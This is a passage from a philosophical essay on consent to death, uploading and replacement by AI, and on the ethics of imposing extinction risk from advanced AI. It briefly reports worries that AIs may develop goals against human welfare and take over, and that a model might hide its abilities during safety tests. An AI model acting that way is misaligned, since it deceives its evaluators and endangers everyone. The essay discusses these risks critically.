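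Hendrycks answers that nobody can control the future so precisely, and that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and the AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. The preserve would also last only as long as its far more powerful neighbours respected it. Even so, the proposal seriously weakens the case for extinction, because if a successor can have practically everything that makes its future valuable while humans live on, letting humans die out adds almost no value, even on the total view.

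### From a better outcome to the right to cause it

Even if Shiller is right that the artificial minds would be conscious and happy, that their happiness would count in full, and that there would be no room for humans, it would take another premise to show that anyone may replace humanity with them. Most people would say that a surgeon who killed one healthy visitor and used the organs to save five patients had produced a better outcome, but most would still call it murder. Strict utilitarians can supply the premise, since they think one ought to do whatever produces the best outcome. Others need a reason to think that the people who would be replaced have no claim to remain.

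Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and are presumably conscious individuals with hopes of their own. He bets that even Page would want humans to fight back. He asks whether, if that is speciesism, it was racism when Native Americans did not want English colonists to wipe them out. He appeals to the basic rights to life, liberty and property, and would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to impose it by force.

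Shiller avoids the difficulty by speaking of what "we" should do "as a species". But particular people in companies and governments, rather than the species, would decide to build the successor, and their actions would affect billions of others. Someone whom Shiller convinces can choose not to have children and can try to persuade others to do the same. Anyone who refuses still has the same claim to go on living and to raise a family, however happy the artificial minds would be.

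## May a person accept death or replacement for themselves?

Someone who accepts Shiller's argument might want to do more than remain childless. They might offer to die so that an artificial mind could have their share of the world's resources, or give up their body and live on as software, or build artificial offspring instead of having children. Many people would find these choices strange, but adults are usually free to make strange choices about their own lives.

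### The right to choose one's own death

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. Others may plead with him, but "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". Mill thought that people generally know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, and that when the public interferes in private conduct, it usually does so in the wrong place.

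Mill gives two examples of limits on this freedom. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that others know to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, they may pull him back, because he wants to cross the river, not fall into it. If the bridge is merely risky, they may only warn him. Mill also thought the law was right not to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because the reason for respecting people's choices is to protect their freedom, and this choice would end it. The slavery example need not rule out choosing death, even though death also ends a person's freedom, because a dead person, unlike a slave, has no wishes for others to overrule.

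In *The Philosopher's Brief*, Dworkin, Nagel and colleagues (1996) asked the US Supreme Court to recognize a terminally ill patient's right to a willing doctor's help in dying. The six philosophers included political opponents such as John Rawls and Robert Nozick. They argued that how people want to die depends on what they think makes life valuable, and that the state should no more impose a view about that than it should impose a religion. A doctor who lets an unwilling patient bleed to death in order to take his organs violates the patient's right not to be killed. But they argued that it makes no sense to cite that right as a reason to refuse a competent patient who wants to die. The right they defended would not oblige any doctor to help.

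The Court unanimously rejected the claim in June 1997. According to an analysis in The New York Review of Books, five of the justices left open the possibility of such a right in principle. The philosophers had asked for a right only for the dying. They accepted that a state might turn away healthy people who wanted to die if most of them would later be grateful. Their position therefore gives less support to a healthy volunteer for replacement than to a cancer patient.

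### Can a person's worth be traded?

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant denied that people have this authority over their own lives. He thought every rational being is an end in itself and never merely a tool. A man who kills himself to escape misery uses himself as a tool for staying comfortable, and Kant considered this as wrong as using somebody else that way.

Velleman (1999), in *A Right of Self-Termination?*, uses this idea to reply to the six philosophers. He begins by observing that what is good for a person matters only if the person matters. People who hate themselves often stop caring whether their lives go well, because they no longer think they are worth the trouble. So each person must have a worth that is not a benefit to anyone, themselves included. Benefits get their importance from this worth, so they cannot outweigh it, just as a means cannot be more important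 than the end it serves. On this view, someone who chooses to die merely because life no longer benefits them wrongly treats their own worth as something that can be traded for benefits.

Velleman agrees that others should usually defer to a person's judgment of what is good for them, but he does not think they must defer to someone who claims to have no worth. Such a person can hardly demand deference out of respect while denying that they have anything worthy of respect. He allows for death when a person can no longer live with dignity, such as when unbearable pain has destroyed their ability to think about anything else. He is unsure whether he would use force to stop a suicide that he considered immoral.

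McMahan says in *Human Dignity, Suicide, and Assisting Others to Die* that this kind of argument rules out too much. If no benefit can outweigh a person's worth, nobody may drive to the shop for ice cream, because driving slightly raises the risk of death. It would also be wrong for a soldier to throw himself on a grenade if the blast would have maimed his comrades but not killed them. McMahan adds that someone who dies to escape suffering does so for her own sake, which shows that she thinks she matters. Velleman could reply that he objects only to certain reasons for dying, not to risk itself. But people who drive to buy ice cream risk their lives for pleasure, and hardly anyone thinks this insults humanity.

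### When is consent valid?

Where assisted dying is legal, the law requires more than a request. Under Oregon's law, in force since 1997, two doctors must confirm that the patient is a capable adult with less than six months to live. The patient must also hear about alternatives such as hospice care, and can cancel the request at any time. In Canada, the doctor or nurse must normally offer the patient a chance to withdraw just before giving the drug. Some dying patients who expect to lose their mental capacity can waive this step in advance, but the clinician must still stop if the patient resists.

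A bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales had similar conditions. *UK End of Life Bill* (Nugent, 2026), a campaigner's summary, lists a "clear, settled and informed wish", freedom from pressure, assessments by two doctors at least a week apart, approval by a panel, and a period for reflection. Members of Parliament rejected the bill in September 2026 by 286 votes to 270 (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*). Opponents worried that relatives or others might pressure vulnerable people. One member, a cancer surgeon, said he is wrong as often as he is right when he judges whether a patient has six months left.

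Actual consent requires competence, information and freedom from coercion. These rules add a fourth condition, that people can change their mind until the last moment. All four also apply to choices no parliament has yet considered. To be competent, people must be able to understand and weigh the decision, but they don't have to decide wisely. Some people cannot meet the conditions however much they want to. *Dignity Dementia and Death* points out that people dying of Alzheimer's disease rarely still count as capable once they have six months or less to live.

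### Dying so that an AI may exist

Suppose a healthy woman of thirty wants to die so that an AI can run on the electricity she would have used. A doctor would want to rule out depression, but a moral conviction is not an illness, and she may well be competent. The bigger problem is that she may be misinformed. AI companies buy electricity by the gigawatt, so one person's share would make no difference to whether any AI exists. If she believes otherwise, she resembles the man in Mill's example who steps onto a bridge without knowing it is unsafe, because she too is mistaken about what her act will bring about.

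It also matters who gave her the idea. Mill thought people should generally be free to advise others to do whatever those others are free to do, but he was less sure when the adviser profits. A company that urged her to make room for its product would be such an adviser. Velleman worries about people who never asked for the choice. He argues that having the option of dying can take away what makes some people's lives worth living. If people came to admire making way for AI, an elderly man who wanted to go on living might feel he had to justify it.

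Kant left open whether someone may deliberately die for the good of mankind, and most people admire a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. But those comrades already exist and will suffer if he does nothing. On the person-affecting view, the woman's death would rescue no one, because an AI that nobody builds will not suffer.

Her reason may bother other people more than her choice does. Being tired of life is a reason that concerns only her, but if she wants to die because she thinks a human is worth less than the AI that could take their place, her reasoning applies equally to her neighbours. Velleman had a similar reaction when he was having chemotherapy and a fellow philosopher cheerfully defended his own right to smoke himself to death. Velleman felt that the man was belittling the value of every person in the room. The neighbours may reject her reasoning, but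 their offence does not give them control over her life.

### Uploading

Uploading is harder to judge because nobody knows whether it would kill the person. In the simplest version, a machine scans the brain, destroying it in the process, and a computer then runs a simulation of it. The new mind remembers the person's childhood, loves the same people, and believes it has just woken up. The person has survived if a person consists of memories, character and ways of thinking, but if a person is a living body or a particular brain, they died in the scanner, as Torres and Pigliucci believe, and someone else now has their memories.

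The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2010 that a gradual method would be safer. Surgeons might replace one per cent of the brain each month with artificial parts that do the same work. Replacing a hundredth of someone's brain seems very unlikely to kill them, and if no single operation does, they should survive all hundred. Chalmers was reasonably confident that a person would. A critic might answer that people can gradually cease to exist without dying in any particular month, as seems to happen in severe dementia.

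Susan Schneider is more sceptical in her book *Artificial You* (2019). She denies that a mind is a program, because a program is abstract, like an equation, and equations do not think or feel. She also argues that people move through space along a continuous path, as other physical objects do, whereas an uploaded mind would start up on a computer that might be miles from the body. She adds that nobody yet knows whether such a computer would be conscious, and if it were not, the person would not have survived.

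Derek Parfit thought that the question of whether someone survives matters less than people suppose. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a machine that records a traveller's body on Earth, destroys it, and builds an exact replica on Mars. In Parfit's view, someone who knows all this, and that the replica has the traveller's memories and intentions, has nothing more to discover about whether the replica is "really" the traveller. He thought the psychological connection is what matters, and considered this outcome about as good as ordinary survival. His view also answers Torres's objection about copies. Two replicas could not both be the traveller, but each would be connected to him as closely as people are to their own future selves, and it would be odd to call that as bad as death.

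Even Kant's objection to suicide depends on whether a person can leave their body and go on living. He wrote that if people could move from one body to another, as they move from one country to another, they could dispose of their bodies as they liked. He thought they could not change bodies, because he could not conceive of a human life without its body.

This disagreement makes it hard to meet the condition that people know what they are agreeing to. A patient who asks for a lethal drug knows what it will do, but someone who signs up for uploading may believe it will extend their life when it will instead kill them and create someone else with their name. Earlier customers could not help them decide, because every uploaded mind would remember lying down in the scanner and sincerely report that the procedure had worked.

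Still, people can agree to a gamble with unknown odds if they know that it is one. An honest clinic would tell its customers that they might die, that philosophers disagree about whether they would, and that no later test could settle it. Mill thought that if a bridge is only possibly unsafe, others may warn a person who wants to cross it but may not stop them by force. A patient with a month to live might reasonably accept the gamble, while a healthy person of thirty would be risking half a century of life. The gradual method has a further advantage because the person can stop partway.

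Consent to uploading must also cover the life that follows. Whoever owned the computer could pause, copy or alter the mind running on it. Agreeing to this without keeping any power to leave would be close to signing Mill's slavery contract. If the uploaded mind is a new person, the original person would have agreed on someone else's behalf.

### Artificial offspring in place of children

A couple can choose artificial offspring without anyone dying. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, begins with Scheffler's claim that people's lives would lose much of their meaning if nobody came after them. Scheffler imagines a world in which everyone has become infertile but no one dies early. He expects people there to despair, including those who never wanted children. Danaher infers that people need successors who share their values and carry on their science, art and moral causes,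 whether or not those successors share their genes.

Artificial beings could keep people's projects going, and Danaher thinks they might do it better. They could outlast the Earth and settle around other stars. No woman would have to bear them, and designers might give them a system that warns them of harm without causing pain. He concludes that people have reason to create such offspring, because they have reason to pursue whatever is most likely to keep their projects going.

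He does not call this a duty, and he does not want humans to stop having children. He would have them create artificial offspring slowly and carefully, alongside biological ones. He also wants the artificial offspring to have abilities within the human range or slightly beyond it, because much cleverer beings might stop caring about human projects. His position therefore gives little support to Faggella, who wants a successor whose powers grow without limit.

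Danaher is least convincing on consciousness. He would infer that a machine is conscious from its behaviour, as parents do with their children, and thinks people should worry no more about unconscious machines than about unconscious humans. But children have brains like their parents', which is good evidence that they have similar experiences. A machine built to resemble people might act like them for different reasons, so its makers could devote their lives to raising something that feels nothing.

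Adults are still free not to have biological children, and on the person-affecting view, children who are never conceived have no complaint. A partner who was promised a family might have a complaint, and so might the artificial offspring, if they can suffer. Like babies, they cannot agree to their own creation, and people who create a vulnerable being owe it care. Danaher suggests that artificial offspring might be created as adults who don't need parents, but an adult who relied on its maker for power and repairs would still be a dependant.

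### What a waiver does

*Is Human Dignity the Ground of Human Rights* describes rights as assets, which people can normally waive if they would be worse off with them. The philosopher Frances Kamm, whom Velleman quotes, applies this to a patient who decides to die. The patient gives up the right to live, and so releases others, or perhaps one particular doctor, from the duty not to kill him.

A waiver removes only the complaint of the person who gives it, and it covers only what that person agreed to. Someone who consents to one upload has not consented to a thousand copies. A waiver also does not make an act right in every respect. Velleman, for example, thinks some suicides are wrong even though the person who dies has no complaint.

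Suppose Ruth, who has no dependants, pays a private clinic to upload her. She knows the procedure has a 50 per cent chance of killing her, and it endangers nobody else. If she dies, the clinic has not wronged her. Her friends will grieve, but she did not owe it to them to stay alive.

Now suppose that Ruth has two small children. Velleman learned from having cancer how many other people one person's illness affects, and he asks whether a parent may deprive children of a mother or father merely because life is not worth enough to the parent. Mill thought that a man who cannot support his family because he drinks deserves blame for failing them, not for drinking, and would deserve as much blame if he had put the money into a prudent investment. By the same reasoning, a parent who abandons children to make way for a magnificent AI fails them as much as one who leaves them for a worse reason.

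The children are too young to release Ruth from her duty. Their father can agree to bring them up alone, but that waives only his own claim to her help. The duty does not forbid every risk, since parents may climb mountains and join fire brigades. It may require her to arrange good care for the children, or to wait until they grow up. If the upload worked well, it might even fulfil part of the duty. A mind that still loved the children, earned money and talked to them every evening would give them much of what they need, whether or not it was really Ruth.

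Karl also wants to be uploaded, but the technology does not exist yet. He can get it only by starting a superhuman AI that would invent it but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. He is as competent, well informed and sincere as Ruth, but his consent removes only his own complaint out of eight billion. Even if a million admirers also consent, more than 7.99 billion people still have a complaint. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths.

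Ruth accepts a far greater danger to herself than Karl does, so the difference between them isn't how much each is willing to risk. Karl shares the danger with everyone else, which proves he is sincere but doesn't entitle him to accept it for them, just as a drunk driver gains no right to endanger pedestrians by leaving his own seat belt off. For Mill, a definite risk of harm to others is enough to take an act out of the sphere of personal liberty. Such an act isn't necessarily wrong, since sober drivers also put pedestrians at some risk without asking them. Whether Karl may start the AI depends on what makes such risks acceptable.

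## When is it wrong to put other people at risk of death without asking them?

A rule against ever risking another person's life without permission would forbid driving and much of the rest of ordinary life, so Karl's neighbours cannot rely on it in their reply.

But small risks aren't always acceptable either. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, compares two men. One makes toast, which has a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills his neighbour. The other points a revolver at the neighbour while she sleeps and pulls the trigger, having picked it at random from an enormous pile in which only one gun has a bullet. If the pile is large enough, he is less likely to kill her than the man making toast. Yet anyone may use force to stop him, while nobody may use force to stop the man making toast.

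Philosophers who tried to explain this difference mostly had traffic, pollution or vaccines in mind, where a risk kills some people and the rest survive. It takes some work to apply their answers to a risk that kills either everyone or no one.

### Eight thousand expected deaths

Suppose a company sells a product that exposes each of the world's eight billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Multiplying the number of people by the risk gives 8,000 expected deaths, whether the risks are independent, like those of a rare reaction to a chemical, or shared, like the risk that an AI takes over and kills everyone.

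| | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically zero | 999,999 in a million |
| Chance that everybody dies | practically zero | 1 in a million |

If the risks are independent, the product will kill about 8,000 people, give or take a few hundred. If the risk is shared, the product will kill either everybody or nobody, and almost certainly nobody.

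Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why expected numbers are often a good guide. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, making belts compulsory will save about 100 lives a year, because accidents are so common that luck evens out. Luck can't even out in a single decision about a rare event. It sometimes can if people apply the same rule to many decisions, but Hansson points out that nothing could even out a nuclear war. So 8,000 is a forecast in the independent case, but in the shared case it is an average over a million possible worlds, only one of which people will live in.

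Someone who counts only the expected deaths of people now alive will still call the two risks equally bad. Counting future generations makes the shared risk far worse, because humanity would recover from 8,000 scattered deaths but not from extinction. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10^16 people may yet live on Earth. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would then mean the loss of ten billion lives in expectation, unless good artificial lives made up for the loss.

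Häggström himself thinks arguments about AI work better without appealing to these future lives. He sees no need to discuss people a million years from now when an AI might kill his readers and their families by 2030. Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that giving such weight to the far future conflicts with plausible doubts about *aggregation*, which means adding up different people's gains and losses as if one person had them all. Many philosophers of risk share those doubts and ask instead what each person could object to.

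### Nozick on prohibition and compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of killing someone still violates their right not to be killed, if people have such a right. As Hansson relates, Nozick thought his own tradition could not supply the seemingly obvious solution, a threshold below which risks don't count. In that tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, and if there is no lower limit for harms, there is no obvious reason to set one for probabilities.

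Nozick considered letting people endanger others as long as they pay for any damage. This rule works for a dented car, but it works badly for injuries that people dread. If anyone may break an arm for a fee, everyone will be afraid, and people whose arms are never broken will receive no payment for their fear. The rule fails for death, because nobody can pay the dead. Society may therefore prohibit some dangerous acts.

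He thought that a prohibition could also require compensation. If society forbids a man with epilepsy to drive, the people who are safer as a result should compensate him for his disadvantage, perhaps by helping to pay for taxis. But society owes nothing to a man whom it forbids to play Russian roulette on strangers, because the game isn't an important part of normal life. Smith doubts that an activity's importance in normal life is the relevant difference, since making toast would be just as innocent if hardly anyone owned a toaster.

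If the company's risks were independent, it could at least support the families of the 8,000 dead. But the shared risk would kill everyone if it came true, so any compensation would have to come in advance. Suppose people would accept ten dollars for a one-in-a-million risk of death. At the same rate, Karl would owe each person 100,000 dollars for his 1 per cent risk, or 800 trillion dollars in all, several times the world's annual economic output. Most people would probably want much more, and paying people who have not agreed still leaves them without a choice.

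### A right against risk

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, is willing to say that imposing any risk of harm, however small, infringes a right. This need not rule out driving, because McCarthy follows the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson in denying that rights are absolute. On Thomson's view, people may infringe a right if the good this does clearly outweighs the burden on the person who holds it. For example, someone who will die without a drug may take a little from the supply of a neighbour who is away, but must make up for it later.

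McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. A Sunday drive burdens the people along the road so little that the driver's pleasure justifies it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as a badly injured passenger. In normal circumstances, no amount of good would justify exposing somebody to high levels of radiation without their consent.

Thomson rejected this extension of her view, partly because it seems odd that a passing car should infringe anyone's rights. McCarthy defends it with the example of a man who wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical. If he tips it into a pond, one neighbour faces a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk. If the larger risk infringed a right and the smaller ones didn't, the river would be the better choice, even though using it would probably kill someone.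 McCarthy thinks that the rights of the million people combine into a stronger objection, but admits that nobody fully understands how.

On this view, the company's product involves eight billion small infringements. They are equally serious in the independent and shared cases, because each person bears the same burden in both. Only an enormous benefit could justify the product in either case, and fulfilling Karl's wish to be uploaded is far too small a benefit.

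McCarthy adds that people should normally ask before they infringe a right, even if the good they will do would justify going ahead without consent. They may skip asking if it would be too difficult, as it often is when tiny risks fall on huge numbers of people. A motorist has a stronger claim to this exception than a company that spends years planning a system it believes might kill everyone.

Smith argues that McCarthy's view is too strict about acts like making toast. If making toast infringes the neighbour's rights, then merely wanting toast is enough to override them, which makes rights very weak. McCarthy could reply that someone who plays Russian roulette on the neighbour for the thrill is worse than someone who makes toast, because he intends the risk. Smith responds by imagining a man with a broken toaster, whose friend will make him toast if he plays roulette on the neighbour. This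 man only wants toast, but he is hardly better than someone who plays for the thrill.

Smith's own proposal is that people have a right against acts of which their death would be a normal result, however improbable. A result is normal if it could happen without anything having gone wrong. If the toast killed the neighbour, people would look for a fault, such as bad wiring. Her death from the roulette would need no such explanation, because the bullet had to be in one of the chambers.

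On this view, the company's independent risks infringe everyone's rights if the deaths are a matter of pure chance. The shared risk is harder to judge because the answer depends on how the AI would come to kill. If a disaster would take a string of unlikely malfunctions, building the AI is more like making toast. It is closer to roulette if, as Häggström argues, AIs may develop goals that conflict with human welfare unless their makers prevent it, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. An AI takeover would then need no more explanation than the bullet being in the chamber. Smith allows that people might also have a right against risks that are simply very probable, and anyone who accepts both rights could object to a 10 per cent risk however the AI would come to kill.

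The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks that exposing someone to a risk can diminish their autonomy even if no physical harm follows. If someone hides traps in a field, a walker who misses them all still had fewer safe paths to choose from. A serious risk of extinction leaves no safe path. It is less clear how a one-in-a-million risk reduces anyone's autonomy. Oberdiek's idea also gives no obvious reason to distinguish between independent and shared risks if people can escape neither.

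### Hansson's fair system

Hansson also begins with a right not to be put at risk and asks what could override it. If a benefit to anyone were enough, society could endanger a few people for the convenience of the rest. But if only a benefit to the exposed person counted, a pedestrian could forbid a stranger from driving, because the trip doesn't benefit her.

In Hansson's solution, people in effect exchange risks. A pedestrian puts up with the risk from other people's driving because she may drive too, and with the risk from a nearby factory whose products she never buys because she buys things made near other people's homes. The exchange could still be unjust if one class did all the dangerous work and got little in return. Hansson therefore proposes that nobody should have to bear a risk unless it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

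Hansson gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. A repairman could fix it but would have a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Releasing it would cause about ten deaths in expectation, compared with 0.9 for sending in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could still release the gas, to avoid treating one man so unfairly.

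By this standard, a risk of extinction is fair in one respect, because it falls equally on everyone, including the people who create it. But a farmer who never uses AI would probably benefit less than someone who owns shares in an AI company, while bearing the same risk. The risk is also less mutual than in traffic, since a pedestrian can become a driver but hardly anybody can build a superhuman AI. Companies could partly make up for this by sharing their profits or giving away the medicines that AI discovers. Hansson's rule could therefore permit some risk of extinction if everyone gained enough from it and had a fair share of the benefits.

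A system of exchanging risks can continue after 8,000 independent deaths, and people can improve its rules before it does more harm. But if a shared risk kills everyone, nobody is left to receive the benefits they were due in return.

### Ex ante and ex post contractualism

Contractualists also start from the individual. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, we should act in ways that nobody could reasonably reject. This usually means finding the strongest complaint any one person has against each option, then choosing the option where that complaint is weakest. A dying woman's claim to be saved therefore outweighs any number of other people's claims to be spared a headache, because no single person suffers all the headaches.

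When an act risks harm but isn't certain to cause it, contractualists have to decide whether to assess people's complaints before or after the outcome is known. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argued for assessing them beforehand, or ex ante. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one leg in every child. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about 1,000 would die.

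Scanlon originally judged complaints ex post, by how people actually end up. With the second vaccine, some child would almost certainly die, and that child's complaint would be stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg. Frick asks what a parent would choose for a single child. If a life with one paralysed leg is worth 8 out of 10, the second vaccine is better, because it is worth 9.99 on average. The same is true for every child, so Frick thinks they should all get it. Whatever happens, one can tell each family that the choice was in their child's interest. Scanlon later changed his mind and credited Frick.

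On Frick's view, the company's two risks are equivalent. In both cases each person can complain of a one-in-a-million risk of death, and an expected benefit that outweighs this risk would answer the complaint. Ex post contractualists will object strongly to the independent risks, because about 8,000 people will die and each of them will have the strongest possible complaint. The shared risk will probably kill no one and so leave no one with a complaint. Rüger thinks ex post contractualists should take such probabilities into account, and if they do, their objection to the shared risk is tiny. They therefore worry least about a very small chance of killing everyone, because they focus most on actual victims, while people who care about humanity's long future worry about it most.

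Rüger's main objection to Frick involves a villain and 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or shoot at the other 25, leaving those hostages alive with a permanent but fairly minor disfigurement. If people can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will favour sparing her. If the glass is opaque and any hostage might be in the weak box, each has slightly better prospects if the villain shoots at that box, so Frick's view favours the shot that kills. Rüger sees no reason why it should matter whether the glass is opaque.

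When everyone shares a risk of extinction, no one is in Zeta's position. Either all eight billion people would die or none would, so better information would not reveal an unlucky person whom everyone else was sacrificing. Frick's reasoning is therefore easier to defend here than in the hostage case, provided that the gamble improves each person's prospects. Karl's gamble does not, because his neighbours bear a 1 per cent risk for a technology that he wants and they may not want.

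The strongest individual complaint against a 10 per cent risk of death is the same whether one person faces it or eight billion do, so looking only at the strongest complaint ignores how many people are at risk. Frick recognises a similar problem in the case of a trapped miner. The money needed to rescue him could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for 1,000 other workers from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, which would save about 20 lives. The trapped miner has the strongest single claim, but Frick thinks rescuing him would go too far if enough other workers were expected to die as a result. He allows considerations from outside contractualism, such as the total loss of life, to decide these cases. Those considerations also count heavily against risking extinction.

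Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, is more pessimistic about contractualist attempts to avoid aggregation. She argues that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name. The rest, she says, work only in a few odd cases and would forbid all action if people applied them to everyday conduct that puts others at risk.

### Why extinction is unlike traffic

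Despite their disagreements, these theories draw on some familiar facts about ordinary risks. One is that people can often do something to avoid them. Someone who fears cars can walk on quieter streets or move to the country, though not everybody can afford to move. No one could escape an AI that kills everyone by moving away or by refusing to use the company's products.

People also tolerate danger partly because societies learn from accidents. Engineers study car crashes and redesign the cars, which makes later deaths a little less likely. This doesn't help those who died, but it gives everyone else a reason to accept the danger. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it or to punish those responsible, so the threat of punishment cannot make anyone careful beforehand.

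Other catastrophes share some of these features, and someone killed in a car crash cannot be repaid for their death either. Extinction has all of these features at once, for everyone. A small enough risk of it can still be acceptable. Häggström points out that even crossing a street might start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. He would not object to a new AI if it had only a 1-in-10^30 chance of ending civilisation. But the usual reasons for accepting moderate risks do not apply to extinction, so the acceptable level must be much lower than it is for risks that people can survive and correct.

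### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a canal bridge begins to open for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse the offer.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then about to release OpenAI's GPT-5. He sees three differences. The taxi driver's odds are known, while nobody has a reliable figure for the AI. Four lives are at stake in the taxi and eight billion with the AI. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas Altman had asked few people or none. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver.

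The taxi comparison leaves out how much good the AI might do. Häggström admits that saving five minutes is trivial compared with the possible benefits of GPT-5, but he thinks the harm is so much greater still that the comparison holds. A defender of AI could change the example so that the taxi carries a dying passenger and the hospital is across the canal. Most people would then at least consider the jump. Bostrom's comparison of advanced AI to risky surgery relies on the same idea.

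A harmless outcome does not settle whether a risk was acceptable. This applies to OpenAI's release of GPT-5, which came the day after the date on Häggström's paper and did not cause a catastrophe. Hansson describes an engineer who sends a heavy load over a bridge that has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing. Even if the bridge holds, she should not have done it. The same is true of the physicists who tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, if they had any serious doubt about whether it would ignite the atmosphere.

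The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that everyone has a personal *Faust parameter*, the highest probability of extinction they would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He put his own at 2 per cent, which amounts to 160 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Häggström says only that his own figure is far above 1 in 10^30 and far below the present danger. He hesitates to forbid a one-in-a-million risk on the basis of its 8,000 expected deaths alone, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

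A Faust parameter also reflects how someone feels about a gamble, which varies from person to person. If Aaronson would accept a 2 per cent risk and his neighbour would accept only one in a billion, his willingness doesn't waive any claim she has against being put at risk.

Häggström warns against applying the 2 per cent figure separately to every new model. If GPT-5 is allowed a 2 per cent risk, so are GPT-6 and the next versions of Claude and Gemini. With a fresh 2 per cent risk each time, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98^*n*, or about 82 per cent after ten. Extinction becomes more likely than survival at the 35th release, when the chance of having survived falls to 49.3 per cent.

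Real releases are not so independent. Surviving 20 of them is some evidence that the next similar one is safe, while a single model with new abilities might carry most of the danger. But Häggström's warning does not depend on the exact figure. Aaronson meant his 2 per cent to cover AI development as a whole. If it were divided equally among 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. If several companies each took the whole 2 per cent, their combined risk would exceed Aaronson's limit, even if every one of them sincerely accepted it.

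### How large is the risk?

Nobody can measure the chance of extinction from AI by counting past cases, because there are none. In August 2025, Häggström judged the current risk to be well into double-digit percentages. He is a vocal critic of the AI companies, but some of the people who run them have given similar figures. He cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2023 put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent.

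For an older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 per cent.

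These figures are weak evidence. The survey dates from autumn 2023, before any of today's leading systems existed, and Grace and colleagues point out that experts in AI are not experts in forecasting. "As bad as extinction" can also include futures in which people survive. Still, the estimates are far above what regulators would normally allow. According to Hansson, the most common proposals for an acceptable risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. A 10 per cent risk is a thousand times higher than 1 in 10,000, and a risk a hundred times smaller would still be ten times higher.

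Doubting these estimates does not justify ignoring them, because people need better evidence to treat a danger as absent when more is at stake. Hansson gives the example of a man who has carefully checked a revolver and may say he knows it is empty. He can still reasonably refuse to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger. For this reason, Häggström wants AI developers to be required to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He thinks they have failed to do so, partly because no testing can cover every situation a model will meet, and partly because a model might hide its abilities during the tests.

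### The risks of not building AI

Aaronson defends his 2 per cent by pointing out that humanity faces other threats, which AI might save people from. This is a serious argument. Suppose war, engineered plagues and other dangers have a 6 per cent chance of ending humanity this century, and AI would halve that. An AI that added a 2 per cent risk of its own would then lower the total risk to about 5 per cent, but one that added 10 per cent would raise it to about 13 per cent.

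The argument also depends on AI reducing the other dangers, and it could increase some of them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes comments expressing concern about the misuse of AI for chemical and biological threats. Building a dangerous AI now should also usually be compared with delaying it, rather than with never building one. If a few more years of safety research would remove most of the risk, the benefits would have to be urgent to justify not waiting.

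Companies often add that if they held back, a less careful rival would build the same thing. If true, this matters, because a company that stopped would do little to protect anyone. But every rival can make the same argument, and together they create the danger that each calls inevitable. Häggström compares them to people who overuse a shared resource because they expect everyone else to. He thinks this helps explain what the companies do but does not excuse it.

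Under a theory based on rights, imposing a risk is different from failing to remove one. A person who declines to build an AI has not exposed anyone to an asteroid or a plague, while Karl would be the source of his neighbours' risk. But the right to life can count both for and against building AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study, treats this right as the starting point for judging AI's threat to human existence, and notes that the bodies that monitor the right have also discussed how AI could help fulfil it by improving health.

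## Can the prospect of longer lives replace the consent of those put at risk?

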